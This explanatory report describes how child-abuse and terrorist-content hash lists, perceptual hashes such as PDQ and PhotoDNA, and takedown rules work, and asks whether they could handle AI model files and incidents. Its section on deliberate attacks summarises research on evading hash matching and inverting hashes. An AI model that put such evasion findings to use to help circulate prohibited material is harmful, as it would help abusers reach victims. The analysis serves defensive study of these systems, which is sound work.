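# Shared hash lists and takedown rules as a model for responding to AI incidents

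## How hash lists and takedown work, and what an AI incident is

A hash list is a shared collection of short codes, each computed from a picture, video or other file that someone has checked and found to be prohibited. Online platforms check uploads against the list, so one organisation's finding lets many others block the same file without looking at it. Such lists exist for images of child sexual abuse, terrorist material and intimate pictures shared without the consent of the person shown. Takedown laws based on notice and removal require a company that stores material for its users to delete an item after it receives a valid complaint. Platforms and lawmakers built both systems for media files, mainly photographs, video and music. It is an open question whether these systems could also deal with a harmful AI model shared as a file, the pictures and text that models produce, or AI systems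 that take actions of their own.

### One photograph, from report to block

Suppose someone on a file-sharing site finds a photograph of a child being sexually abused and reports it to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that runs a hotline for such reports. Specialists call such a photograph child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. An analyst judges whether it breaks the law. According to the IWF's *Image Hash List*, a description of the service for companies, at least two people assess each image independently before it goes on the list. The IWF's *All-time hash data* explains that when a picture doesn't reveal the subject's age, as can happen with a sixteen-year-old, assessors draw on a British police database of identified victims. They also grade the severity of the abuse and label what the picture shows, so that companies in several countries can use the entry under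 their own laws.

Software then computes the file's hash, a short string used to recognise the file without storing or viewing it. The IWF adds the hash to its list, which it updates daily. Member companies, including social networks, file hosts and search engines, receive the hashes but not the photographs. They download the list under licence or consult it through a Microsoft cloud service.

Some days later another user tries to post the same photograph on a social network that belongs to the scheme. The network's servers compute the hash of the upload, find it on the list and refuse the file. The network can also check stored files against the list to find copies that users posted before the hash existed. According to *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), a guide from the industry association Tech Coalition, companies also report what they find to authorities, such as the National Center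 for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and may take action against the account.

The loop has five steps: verify, hash, share, match, act. People make the labour-intensive judgement once, and software applies the result whenever the file turns up. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, compares this with anti-virus software, which recognises malicious files by their signatures (Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*). As with anti-virus signatures, matching finds only what somebody has already confirmed, so it misses new images. For those, companies use human reviewers and classifiers, which are programs that estimate from an image's content whether it is likely to be abusive.

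The IWF checks an image before listing its hash, but with StopNCII.org the participating platforms do the checking, after they find a match. The service is for people who fear the spread of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of them, real or AI-generated, that others share without their consent. The person selects the picture on a phone or computer, and the device computes the hash and sends only that, so no assessor sees the picture. Each platform looks for matches and, as *How StopNCII.org Works* explains, removes those that violate its own policy on intimate images.

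### Exact and approximate matching

The type of hash determines whether the loop catches an altered copy. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes. The best-known example, SHA-256, reduces a file of practically any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit in a computer's memory, begins 185f8db3. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the American government's specification, describes it as computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash, so a match is close to proof that two files are identical. A mismatch doesn't show how similar they are. Changing one pixel of a photograph breaks the match, and so does saving a JPEG as a PNG, an example from the University of Massachusetts course notes *Cryptographic hashes and Perceptual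 hashes*.

A perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes, recompresses or slightly edits an image. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ are the main examples in use. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified perceptual hash. A program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five squares by five. It averages the brightness within each square, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 for each darker one. The hash of Ofcom's sample photograph is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

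Changing one pixel will almost certainly not change the hash. If each square contains 10,000 pixels and brightness runs from 0 to 255, turning one pixel from black to white raises its square's average by 255/10,000, or about 0.03 of a brightness step. That flips the square's digit only if the average was already almost exactly on the dividing line. A heavier edit, such as a large logo in one corner, might flip two of the 25 digits.

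Software compares two hashes of this kind by measuring the distance between them, for instance by counting the positions at which they differ. It declares a match if the distance is no greater than a preset match threshold. The copy with the logo matches the original at a threshold of three but not at a threshold of one. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Ofcom notes that platforms can set the threshold to suit the purpose, but no known perceptual hash function avoids both missed copies and false matches.

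Similarity here means that the whole images look alike, regardless of what they show. In Ofcom's example, two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

### Removing, keeping out and searching

Debates about platforms often run together three duties that a law can impose on a host.

Removal on notice requires a host to delete one item at one address after somebody complains about it. *The Death of ‘No Monitoring Obligations’* describes the traditional system, in which hosts have no general duty to monitor what users store and risk liability only if they fail to act promptly once they know of the material.

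A duty to prevent re-upload, which lawyers call "staydown", goes further because the host must recognise the item even when a different user uploads it under a different file name. Handling complaints one by one cannot achieve this, because the host needs an identifier tied to the content rather than its address.

A duty to search applies even when nobody has complained. Britain has such a duty for child abuse images. The IWF notes that the codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023 require services to use hash matching to detect and remove these images.

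Suppose a victim reports a photograph on a site and the host deletes it. An hour later, another user posts a second copy. A host with only a removal duty may leave that copy up until the victim finds and reports it, whereas a host with a staydown duty must block it. A third copy has been in another user's folder since last year, and the host will find it only by searching its own storage. People probably confuse these duties because the same hash comparison can be used for both staydown and searching. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content*, a 2025 study from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, raises the further problem that copies may spread to other platforms after the first one has acted. Sharing hashes between companies addresses those copies, which a duty on one company does not cover.

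### AI models as files

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences others, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model does its task well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without further permission from the developer. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still change the model or switch it off.

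People usually make a new model by training an existing one further on new data, which costs far less than starting from nothing. The result is called a fine-tune. It can be a complete new set of weights, as large as the original, or an adapter, which is a small add-on file that changes what the base model produces. The most common type of adapter, the LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a compact correction to them. For example, if the base model has a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the LoRA supplies two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the computer uses W + BA in place of W. The base table holds about 16.8 million numbers, and the two thin tables together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter works only with its base model, but it is quick to make, copy and send.

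Users upload and download all these files on model hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai, which work much like photo-sharing sites. Each file has an uploader and an address, and the host can delete the file from its site but can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

A model can be hashed like any other file, but changing the last decimal place of one weight among billions completely changes its SHA-256 hash while leaving its behaviour practically the same. Perceptual hashes for images don't help, because they measure patterns of light and dark. Some researchers are therefore developing model fingerprints, which are measurements of a model's weights or behaviour meant to identify the model even after its file changes.

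An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, over many steps and with little human oversight. It consists of a model and the software that connects it to tools. An agent's actions may leave traces in several companies' logs without producing a file that any of them could hash.

### What counts as an AI incident

The most widely discussed definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve "AI incident" for cases in which harm has happened. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human or other legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.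 An event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. Incidents include harms from deliberate misuse and from interactions between several agents.

"AI incident" here covers three situations that matter for hash lists and removal duties. The first is a harmful model file in circulation, such as a fine-tune made to generate child abuse images and posted on a model host. In the OECD's terms, the file is a hazard until its use leads to harm and part of an incident afterwards. The wider usage is more practical because a host looking at a download page usually cannot tell whether the file has led to harm. The file itself may also be illegal. CETaS described British plans for new offences of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools that generate CSAM. The second situation is harmful content made by a model, such as a fake nude picture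 of a real person. The third is harmful action by an agent, such as breaking into a computer or sending fraudulent messages.

An entry on a hash list can make another company's computer block a file within seconds. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes incident reporting systems as channels through which companies, users and victims inform the institutions that oversee AI products. Those institutions can use the information to prevent repeats or discover new risks. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting scheme, which gives no specific guidance on corrective action after an incident.

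### Five questions for every system

Anyone who wants to apply hash lists and takedown rules to AI incidents has to decide who verifies an item, what identifier the participants share, who must act on it, how fast they must act, and how to handle altered copies and mistakes.

An assessor can verify a photograph by looking at it, but to verify a model, someone has to run it, examine its training data or trust the uploader's description. The identifier may be a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash or a fingerprint. Ofcom warns that switching to a new hash function would probably mean rebuilding the database, since nobody knows how to convert old entries, and keeping the original files to rehash them is costly and sometimes illegal. Companies can also share information about accounts, addresses or behaviour, which is known as signal sharing.

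The party that must act may be a company that joined a scheme voluntarily or any host that a law covers. Removal time normally runs from the notice until the material is no longer available at that address. American law, for example, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Some measurements start from the first posting instead. If a picture is posted on Monday, reported on Thursday and removed on Friday, the removal time is one day by the first measure and four days by the second.

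False matches and false entries call for different remedies. A false match affects one innocent file, which a moderator can review and restore. Sexton wants robust means of redress for such cases, and CETaS describes appeals to human reviewers as a regular stage of moderation. A false entry affects every platform that uses the list, and outsiders can hardly detect it. Ofcom observes that where possessing the original images is a crime, it may be impossible to establish why a hash is on the list, or whether somebody added it by mistake or on purpose.

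## The shared hash lists for child sexual abuse images

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, both charities, keep the best-known hash lists of child sexual abuse images. The technology behind the lists dates from 2009, so researchers, police and critics have had time to examine how well matching works, whom it harms and what it misses.

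### How the lists arose and who checks an entry

NCMEC opened its CyberTipline in 1998 to collect reports of suspected child exploitation from the public and from internet companies. Much of the reported material has circulated before. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions. People sometimes deliberately alter the files they share, and websites sometimes convert them to another format, so cryptographic hashes miss many of the copies.

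Microsoft released its perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, in 2009. More than 70 companies use it, including Cloudflare and Dropbox, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024). The IWF began hashing images in 2015. In December 2019 it started sharing its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform, so that companies could get both organisations' entries in one place. The IWF contributed more than 420,000 hashes, bringing the platform's total to more than 3.5 million, according to its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019).

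People verify every entry on both lists. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they share its hash. At the IWF, assessors grade each item from A, the most severe, to C, following British sentencing guidelines, and a separate team checks their work. Of the 514,831 images and videos that the IWF assessed in 2025, 317,101 were new to its list. Staff reviewed the other two-fifths for quality or to add detail to their labels.

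A third large collection belongs to Thorn, an American charity that supplies companies with a detection tool called Safer. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) describes matching against material that NCMEC and other organisations have verified.

| Collection, end of 2025 | Entries | Users |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | more than 12.1 million hashes | 78 companies |
| IWF | 3,049,074 image and 175,011 video hashes | 54 members |
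| Thorn (Safer) | 6.3 million image and 64 million video hashes | more than 80 platforms |

Adding up the rows would count many images and companies twice, because the organisations exchange hashes and a company can use more than one list.

### How PDQ reduces a picture to 256 bits

The details of PhotoDNA are secret, but anyone can inspect PDQ. Facebook (now Meta) developed PDQ and released the code in August 2019, along with a companion for video. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company said it hoped more companies and non-profit groups would be able to use the technology.

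PDQ first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and replaces each pixel's colour with a single brightness value, which is 0.299 times its red value plus 0.587 times its green plus 0.114 times its blue. A brownish pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 gets a brightness of 124.2. The software then blurs the picture slightly and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) illustrates each of these stages.

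PDQ then applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shifts between light and dark to fine ripples, and gives a number for the strength of each pattern. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 block of numbers for the broad patterns. Resizing or recompressing a picture mostly affects the fine ripples, so the numbers PDQ keeps barely change.

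Finally, the software finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest. This produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. PDQ also scores the picture's level of detail from 0 to 100. The documentation for haileyok's *gopdq* (2026), an independent version of the program, advises users to discard hashes with a score below 50, since a nearly blank picture has too little detail for the software to use.

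The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. For example, the characters 7 and 5 stand for 0111 and 0101, which differ by one bit. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, or 128 of 256. Meta's designers found that counting a distance of 30 or less as a match gave good results. In an example that Cole reproduces, compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits of its hash, and shrinking it by three-quarters changed 10. The hash of a different picture differed by 120 bits.

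Police have tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten Australian investigations (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*). They converted each image to a randomly chosen file format, and 99.96 per cent of the copies stayed within the threshold of 30. In about 95 per cent of cases the hash did not change at all. PDQ also matched most copies with added text, but it did much worse when an edit removed or rearranged part of the picture, as its designers had warned. The researchers judged it robust for pictures that nobody had altered to defeat it.

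### PhotoDNA and the trouble with video

Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA's design, and companies must sign a confidentiality agreement to obtain it. Outsiders know it from a general description by one of its inventors and from what appears to be a copy of the program, leaked in 2021. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues tested the leaked copy and found that it behaved as a perceptual hash should. According to Prokos's slides about the same work, the program standardises the picture, measures how brightness changes across it, divides it into regions and joins the regions' values into one hash. The hash is 144 bytes (1,152 bits) long, four and a half times the length of PDQ's.

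Security researchers usually object to this kind of secrecy because it prevents outsiders from looking for faults. Prokos and colleagues assume that Microsoft and NCMEC fear public study would help offenders avoid detection.

PhotoDNA gave the charities a common format for still images, but video had no equivalent. A video hash has to summarise thousands of frames and their order, and engineers have solved this in incompatible ways. Meta's method, TMK+PDQF, samples 15 frames a second, measures each with a variant of PDQ and averages the measurements over various periods. The resulting hash is 258 kilobytes, about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ image hash, although the first kilobyte is enough to tell most videos apart.

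Google and Meta use different video hash formats, and no program can convert a hash from one to the other. A company could therefore receive a list of confirmed abuse videos and be unable to match anything against it. To solve this problem, the industry's Tech Coalition began the Video Hash Interoperability Project with NCMEC, Meta and Google in March 2022. NCMEC and Thorn computed new hashes in both formats for more than 220,000 known videos. According to Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, the total has since passed 784,000 videos, more than 435,000 of them in 2025.

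### False matches among billions of uploads

In 2025 Thorn's customers ran 415.4 billion files through Safer, and 1,458,545 of them, about 3.5 per million, matched a hash of known abuse material. When matches are this rare, even a tiny false-positive rate could make a large share of them wrong.

Take an imaginary platform that receives a billion pictures a day, of which 3,500 are copies of listed images, roughly the rate that Thorn found. Assume that the software catches all of them. The number of innocent pictures that also match depends on the false-match rate:

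| False-match rate | Innocent pictures matched per day | Share of all matches that are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 74% |

At the middle false-positive rate, the software wrongly flags only one innocent picture in every million, but more than a fifth of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

The rate of false matches also rises with the length of the list, because the software compares every upload with every entry. Checking a billion uploads a day against three million entries takes 3,000 trillion comparisons. To keep false matches to 1,000 a day, the error rate per comparison must be no more than about one in three trillion.

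The number of false matches has to be measured on real uploads, because it cannot be calculated from the length of the hash. If the bits of a PDQ hash were independent coin tosses, the chance that two unrelated pictures came within 30 bits of each other would be less than one in 10<sup>37</sup>, and false matches would practically never happen. But real pictures are not random, and some types of picture can skew the bits. Dalins and colleagues give the example of passport photographs, which all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. False matches come from innocent pictures that happen to have the same broad arrangement of light and dark as a listed one.

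The threshold also has a large effect on the number of false flags. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, estimated that a messaging service carrying 4.5 billion images a day would wrongly flag about a million of them daily with PDQ's threshold set at 70. Meta's designers suggest a much stricter threshold of 30, so the estimate describes what would happen if a platform tried to catch many more altered copies, not what happens now.

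A small team of human reviewers can check the 4,500 matches in the middle row of the table and discard the 1,000 innocent ones, although no company could employ enough people to look at a billion pictures a day. The team has to do this before the company closes an account or sends a report, because neither is easy to undo. Prokos and colleagues note that companies often ban users they have reported, and that the ban can remain even after police conclude that the match was false. A wrongly banned user may lose years of email and family photographs.

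Nobody outside the companies can tell how often this happens. NCMEC publishes detailed figures on the quality of the reports it receives, but they measure how useful a report is to the police, not whether it is correct. It classed more than 4.5 million reports in 2025 as "informational", either because the company supplied too little for police to act on or because the picture was already widely known. In more than 10 per cent of the industry's reports, staff could not work out where the offence had taken place.

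### Deliberate attacks on the hashes

Ordinary error rates apply only when nobody is trying to fool the software. Researchers have studied two kinds of attack: evasion, which alters a copy of a listed picture so that it no longer matches, and forced collision, which makes a harmless picture match a listed one.

Jain and colleagues tested whether altered images could evade PDQ and four other perceptual hashes, using ordinary photographs as stand-ins for listed images. More than 99.9 per cent of the altered pictures escaped detection while still looking much like the originals. The researchers estimated that raising the threshold enough to make the attack harder would probably cause the system to flag more than a billion images a day.

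Madden and colleagues disputed this kind of result, arguing that earlier researchers had allowed the attacker too many attempts and too much visible damage to the picture. With tighter limits and 100 test photographs, evasion worked on at most 1 per cent of pictures against PDQ, but on up to 92 per cent against PhotoDNA. However, they counted an evasion as successful only if it changed at least 30 per cent of the hash. For PDQ that is about 77 bits, whereas a platform using the suggested threshold loses the match after 30. The study therefore provides little evidence that PDQ would withstand a skilled attacker at the settings platforms are likely to use.

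The evidence on forced collisions is more reassuring. Prokos and colleagues chose 30 random pairs of photographs and tried to make one picture in each pair match the other. They succeeded with 17 pairs for PhotoDNA. They also produced collisions for PDQ, but at a threshold of 90 bits. The pair they present as a close match was 38 bits apart, too far to count at a threshold of 30. Madden and colleagues required a much closer match, about 26 bits for PDQ, and recorded no successes against any hash they tested. A forced collision also has to get past a human reviewer, who would see a harmless picture.

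Researchers disagree over whether a hash can reveal the image it was made from. If it can, a leaked list might expose victims. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports recovering approximate images from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes, although users are often told that perceptual hashes are irreversible. Madden and colleagues had some success with PhotoDNA hashes when all the images were of a similar kind, such as centred faces, but the recovered faces were unrecognisable, and the attempt failed on varied photographs. Until researchers settle the question, it seems wise to treat the lists as confidential, as NCMEC and its partners do.

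Evasion is therefore the more serious weakness in practice. Even so, Safer's users found nearly 1.5 million known files in one year, so evidently many people share this material undisguised or poorly disguised.

### Compulsory reporting and voluntary searching

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires a company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. The law does not require companies to search for this material, and using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary.

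A company that never searches for abuse material will learn of little to report. The figures are consistent with this. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but NCMEC counted just over 300 that submitted a report in 2025, and five of those supplied more than three-quarters of the 21.3 million reports. Some of the companies that reported nothing may have no such material, but the number of reports a company submits depends as much on how hard it searches as on how much abuse material its users share.

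Britain requires services to search for CSAM, whereas the European Union restricts the scanning of private messages. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, so messaging services need an exemption to scan for CSAM even voluntarily. A temporary exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026 while lawmakers were still debating a permanent law.

The exemption is now back in force. The European Parliament voted on 9 July 2026 to accept it only with a restriction, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that member states adopted the amended regulation on 23 July. It runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. The restriction excludes "communications to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse*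 (2026). End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) lists WhatsApp and Signal among the services that remain excluded.

### The dispute over scanning private messages

Critics of scanning object that it searches everyone's correspondence to find a few offenders. They also doubt that it will stay voluntary. Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* reports the fear that if the permanent law counts scanning as a way to reduce risk, companies will scan more to avoid liability. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against what opponents call "chat control", warned of widespread monitoring.

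The industry replies that hash matching is about the least intrusive form of search available. The Tech Coalition stresses that the software compares fingerprints and need not interpret the picture or read the messages around it. This is a fair description for the overwhelming majority of files, which match nothing. But if an innocent picture does match, a stranger may then look at it, so the argument is less reassuring to its owner.

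How much a false match matters depends largely on encryption. On an ordinary social network, the company can already see the picture, so a reviewer who checks the match gives it no new access. With end-to-end encryption, the company can't see the picture, and matching has to happen on the user's own device. A false match would then expose an otherwise secret message. Prokos and colleagues argue that the secrecy of everyone's messages would depend on a hash not designed to resist attack, and that someone might force false matches to expose people who share a particular political picture.

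In 2021 Apple proposed matching photographs on users' devices with a hash called NeuralHash. To address the worry about errors, the system would have decrypted matching pictures only after their number reached a set minimum. Suppose someone has 10,000 innocent photographs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The chance of at least one false match is about 1 per cent, but the chance of at least three is roughly one in six million if the errors are independent. They may not be, since people often take several similar photographs of the same scene, and if one produces a false match, the others may too. A minimum number of matches also does not address objections to the search itself, or the fear that a government could add other kinds of picture to the list.

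Supporters of scanning argue that it protects victims, because blocking copies of abuse images means fewer strangers see the abuse. According to NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report*, police have identified more than 35,620 children from such images, and people still actively trade abuse images of 3,591 of them.

EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement by the centre-right group in the European Parliament, claimed that the lapse of the exemption caused as many as 55,000 missed reports a day, which seems too high. NCMEC received about 58,000 reports a day worldwide in 2025 and traced 9 per cent of them to the United States, which leaves at most about 53,000 a day for all other countries combined. Unless reporting rose sharply in 2026, the lapse in Europe can't have caused 55,000 missed reports a day. The true loss may still have been large,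 because the same statement said that up to 99 per cent of reports originate in voluntary searches.

### New images, and images without end

All the arguments so far concern images that someone has already verified. Safer also includes classifiers, which flagged more than 3.84 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025, over two and a half times the number that matched a known hash. The classifier count is less certain because it consists of predictions, whereas a hash match refers to material that people have checked. But unless most of those predictions were wrong, Thorn's customers encountered more new material than known material.

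When a reviewer confirms that a classifier has correctly flagged a file, they can add it to a hash list so that software can recognise every later copy. The benefit depends on how often people share the same file again. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. The rest were repeats, which software could recognise so that staff did not have to view them again.

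AI-generated images weaken this bargain. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, a 14 per cent rise on the year before according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 3,443 videos among them, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65 per cent of these videos in the most severe category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. The total is small beside the 317,101 new hashes that the IWF added in 2025, but in October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

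NCMEC's count is much higher, at 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025. But more than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI services, which had detected possible CSAM in training data and supplied nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. About 182,000 reports concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

A list entry is useful only if the picture turns up again. Offenders who can generate a new picture whenever they want one have less reason to pass old ones around, so an entry may never match anything. A single computer that produced one image every ten seconds would also make about 3.2 million in a year, six times as many items as the IWF's staff assessed in 2025. Adding assessors could not close a gap that large. A list would still be useful against AI-generated pictures that circulate widely, just as it is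 for photographs.

Assessors also find it harder to tell whether an image is AI-generated. They used to recognise many AI-generated images by their overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025. In some cases they can tell only because they know the child and know that the event never took place. The distinction doesn't matter for a British list, since British law bans such images however they were made. In the United States it can determine whether a crime has occurred. The IWF cites a US district court ruling that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, but not their production.

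## The terrorist-content hash database and its crisis protocol

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation whose members are technology companies, runs a shared hash database for terrorist content. This material is more disputed than photographs of child sexual abuse, which are illegal no matter who posts them, because a video of a terrorist attack can be propaganda on a supporter's account and evidence in an investigator's archive. GIFCT also has a procedure for the hours after an attack, when people may upload copies of a killer's video faster than moderators can review them.

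### What members list and how they treat a match

GIFCT had four members in 2017 and 39 at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, the AI developer Anthropic and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. X, formerly Twitter and one of the founders, left to concentrate on its own safety work. Members must ban terrorist activity in their published rules, handle users' reports and appeals, publish figures on removals and publicly commit to human rights. Not all members use the database, and neither Anthropic nor GitHub is among the 23 companies and services that GIFCT lists as using it or preparing to.

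At first, members could list only pictures and videos from organisations on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIS. In 2019 GIFCT extended the database to footage that attackers stream or record themselves, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents. Members now label entries by the behaviour they show as well as by organisation. About 92 per cent of hashes carry a behavioural label:

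| Behavioural label | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence from an attack | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.07% |

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. That is nearly six hashes per item, presumably because members list altered copies separately and use several hash formats. GIFCT (2025) gave the same number of items a year earlier, although the database gained about 123,500 hashes during that year. Most of the new hashes may have come from copies of items already listed, or members may have withdrawn about as many items as they added.

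The company that finds an item decides whether it fits GIFCT's criteria, computes the hash and adds it to the database. In describing this process, GIFCT mentions no second organisation that checks the item first, whereas NCMEC's analysts review every file before sharing its hash. The safeguard comes later, when another member finds a match and decides under its own rules whether to remove the file, restrict it or leave it alone. GIFCT's diagram shows a person reviewing the match before the platform acts, but each company decides how to use the database.

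### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Most of the times below come from New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry. The last is based on *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), in which Facebook's head of product management says the first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began.

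| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.26 pm | The gunman posts links to his manifesto on Facebook |
| 1.28 pm | He announces the attack on 8chan, a discussion board, with a link to his Facebook page |
| 1.33 pm | The broadcast begins |
| 1.41 pm | Police receive the first emergency call from the scene |
| 1.51 pm | The broadcast stops |
| About 2.02 pm | A Facebook user reports the video for the first time |

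Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and none of them reported it. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, but at their request it kept some details of its response private and did not give the time of removal. The German broadcaster DW put the removal at 1.57 pm, but that is hard to reconcile with the first user report, which came five minutes later. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Before anyone alerted the company, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, so removing the original could no longer stop the video from spreading.

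In the first 24 hours, Facebook stopped more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. It did not publish hourly counts, but on average people tried to post about 17 copies a second, and three or four of those got through. Rosen did not say how many people watched the copies that got through.

Facebook had hashed the original video, but its software missed many of the altered copies. Some users edited the video to defeat matching. Many others altered it unintentionally by filming a television with a phone or recording a computer screen, which adds borders, changes the angle and shifts the picture within the frame. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It caught some of them with experimental software that compared soundtracks, since a phone recording of a screen may look different from the original but sound much the same.

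According to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), the company shared these 800 versions through GIFCT's database, along with web addresses and explanations of how it was applying its rules. By the end of 2025 the database held 90,772 hashes labelled as Christchurch material. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported that copies were still on Facebook a year after the attack.

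### Declaring an incident

The database existed before the Christchurch attack, but the companies sharing it had no agreed way to declare an emergency. In 2019, GIFCT created the Content Incident Protocol, modelled on what the companies had improvised that March. It used the protocol that October, after a gunman streamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

In September 2025 GIFCT retired this protocol and two types of activation it had added later. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* describes three replacements. The choice among them depends mainly on what the attacker has left online, and they are not levels of severity. The last column below gives the number of activations of each type between January and 2 October 2026, as recorded in GIFCT's public log, *Incident Response Activity*.

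| Activation type | When GIFCT uses it | Uses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice produced material such as a livestream of the killing | 7 |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but produced no footage of the attack | 6 |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | 8 |

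GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents in 2025 but activated the framework for only 14. For a Perpetrator Content Incident, GIFCT's Operating Board, on which member companies sit, must formally decide to activate it. GIFCT's staff then review the material and notify all members and the relevant governments, and GIFCT sends members updates while the incident lasts. Members can add hashes of the attacker's video under a label for that attack. The label covers only what the attacker or an accomplice produced, so a bystander's video does not qualify.

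GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* explains that, under the original protocol, an incident closed when members could confirm that the volume of material and its potential impact had noticeably decreased. GIFCT then held a formal debriefing. GIFCT's description of the current framework includes no test for when an incident closes. Members still receive an intelligence bulletin after each activation, and governments and civil society groups attend a debriefing after a Perpetrator Content Incident.

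GIFCT activated the original protocol on 14 May 2022, the day a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. New Zealand's Classification Office acted in parallel with GIFCT, using a new emergency power to ban material from the attack. By the end of 2025 the database held 46,280 hashes with the Buffalo label. The first Perpetrator Content Incident came on 16 December 2025, after an attacker streamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow. Members had added 6,652 hashes by the end of that month.

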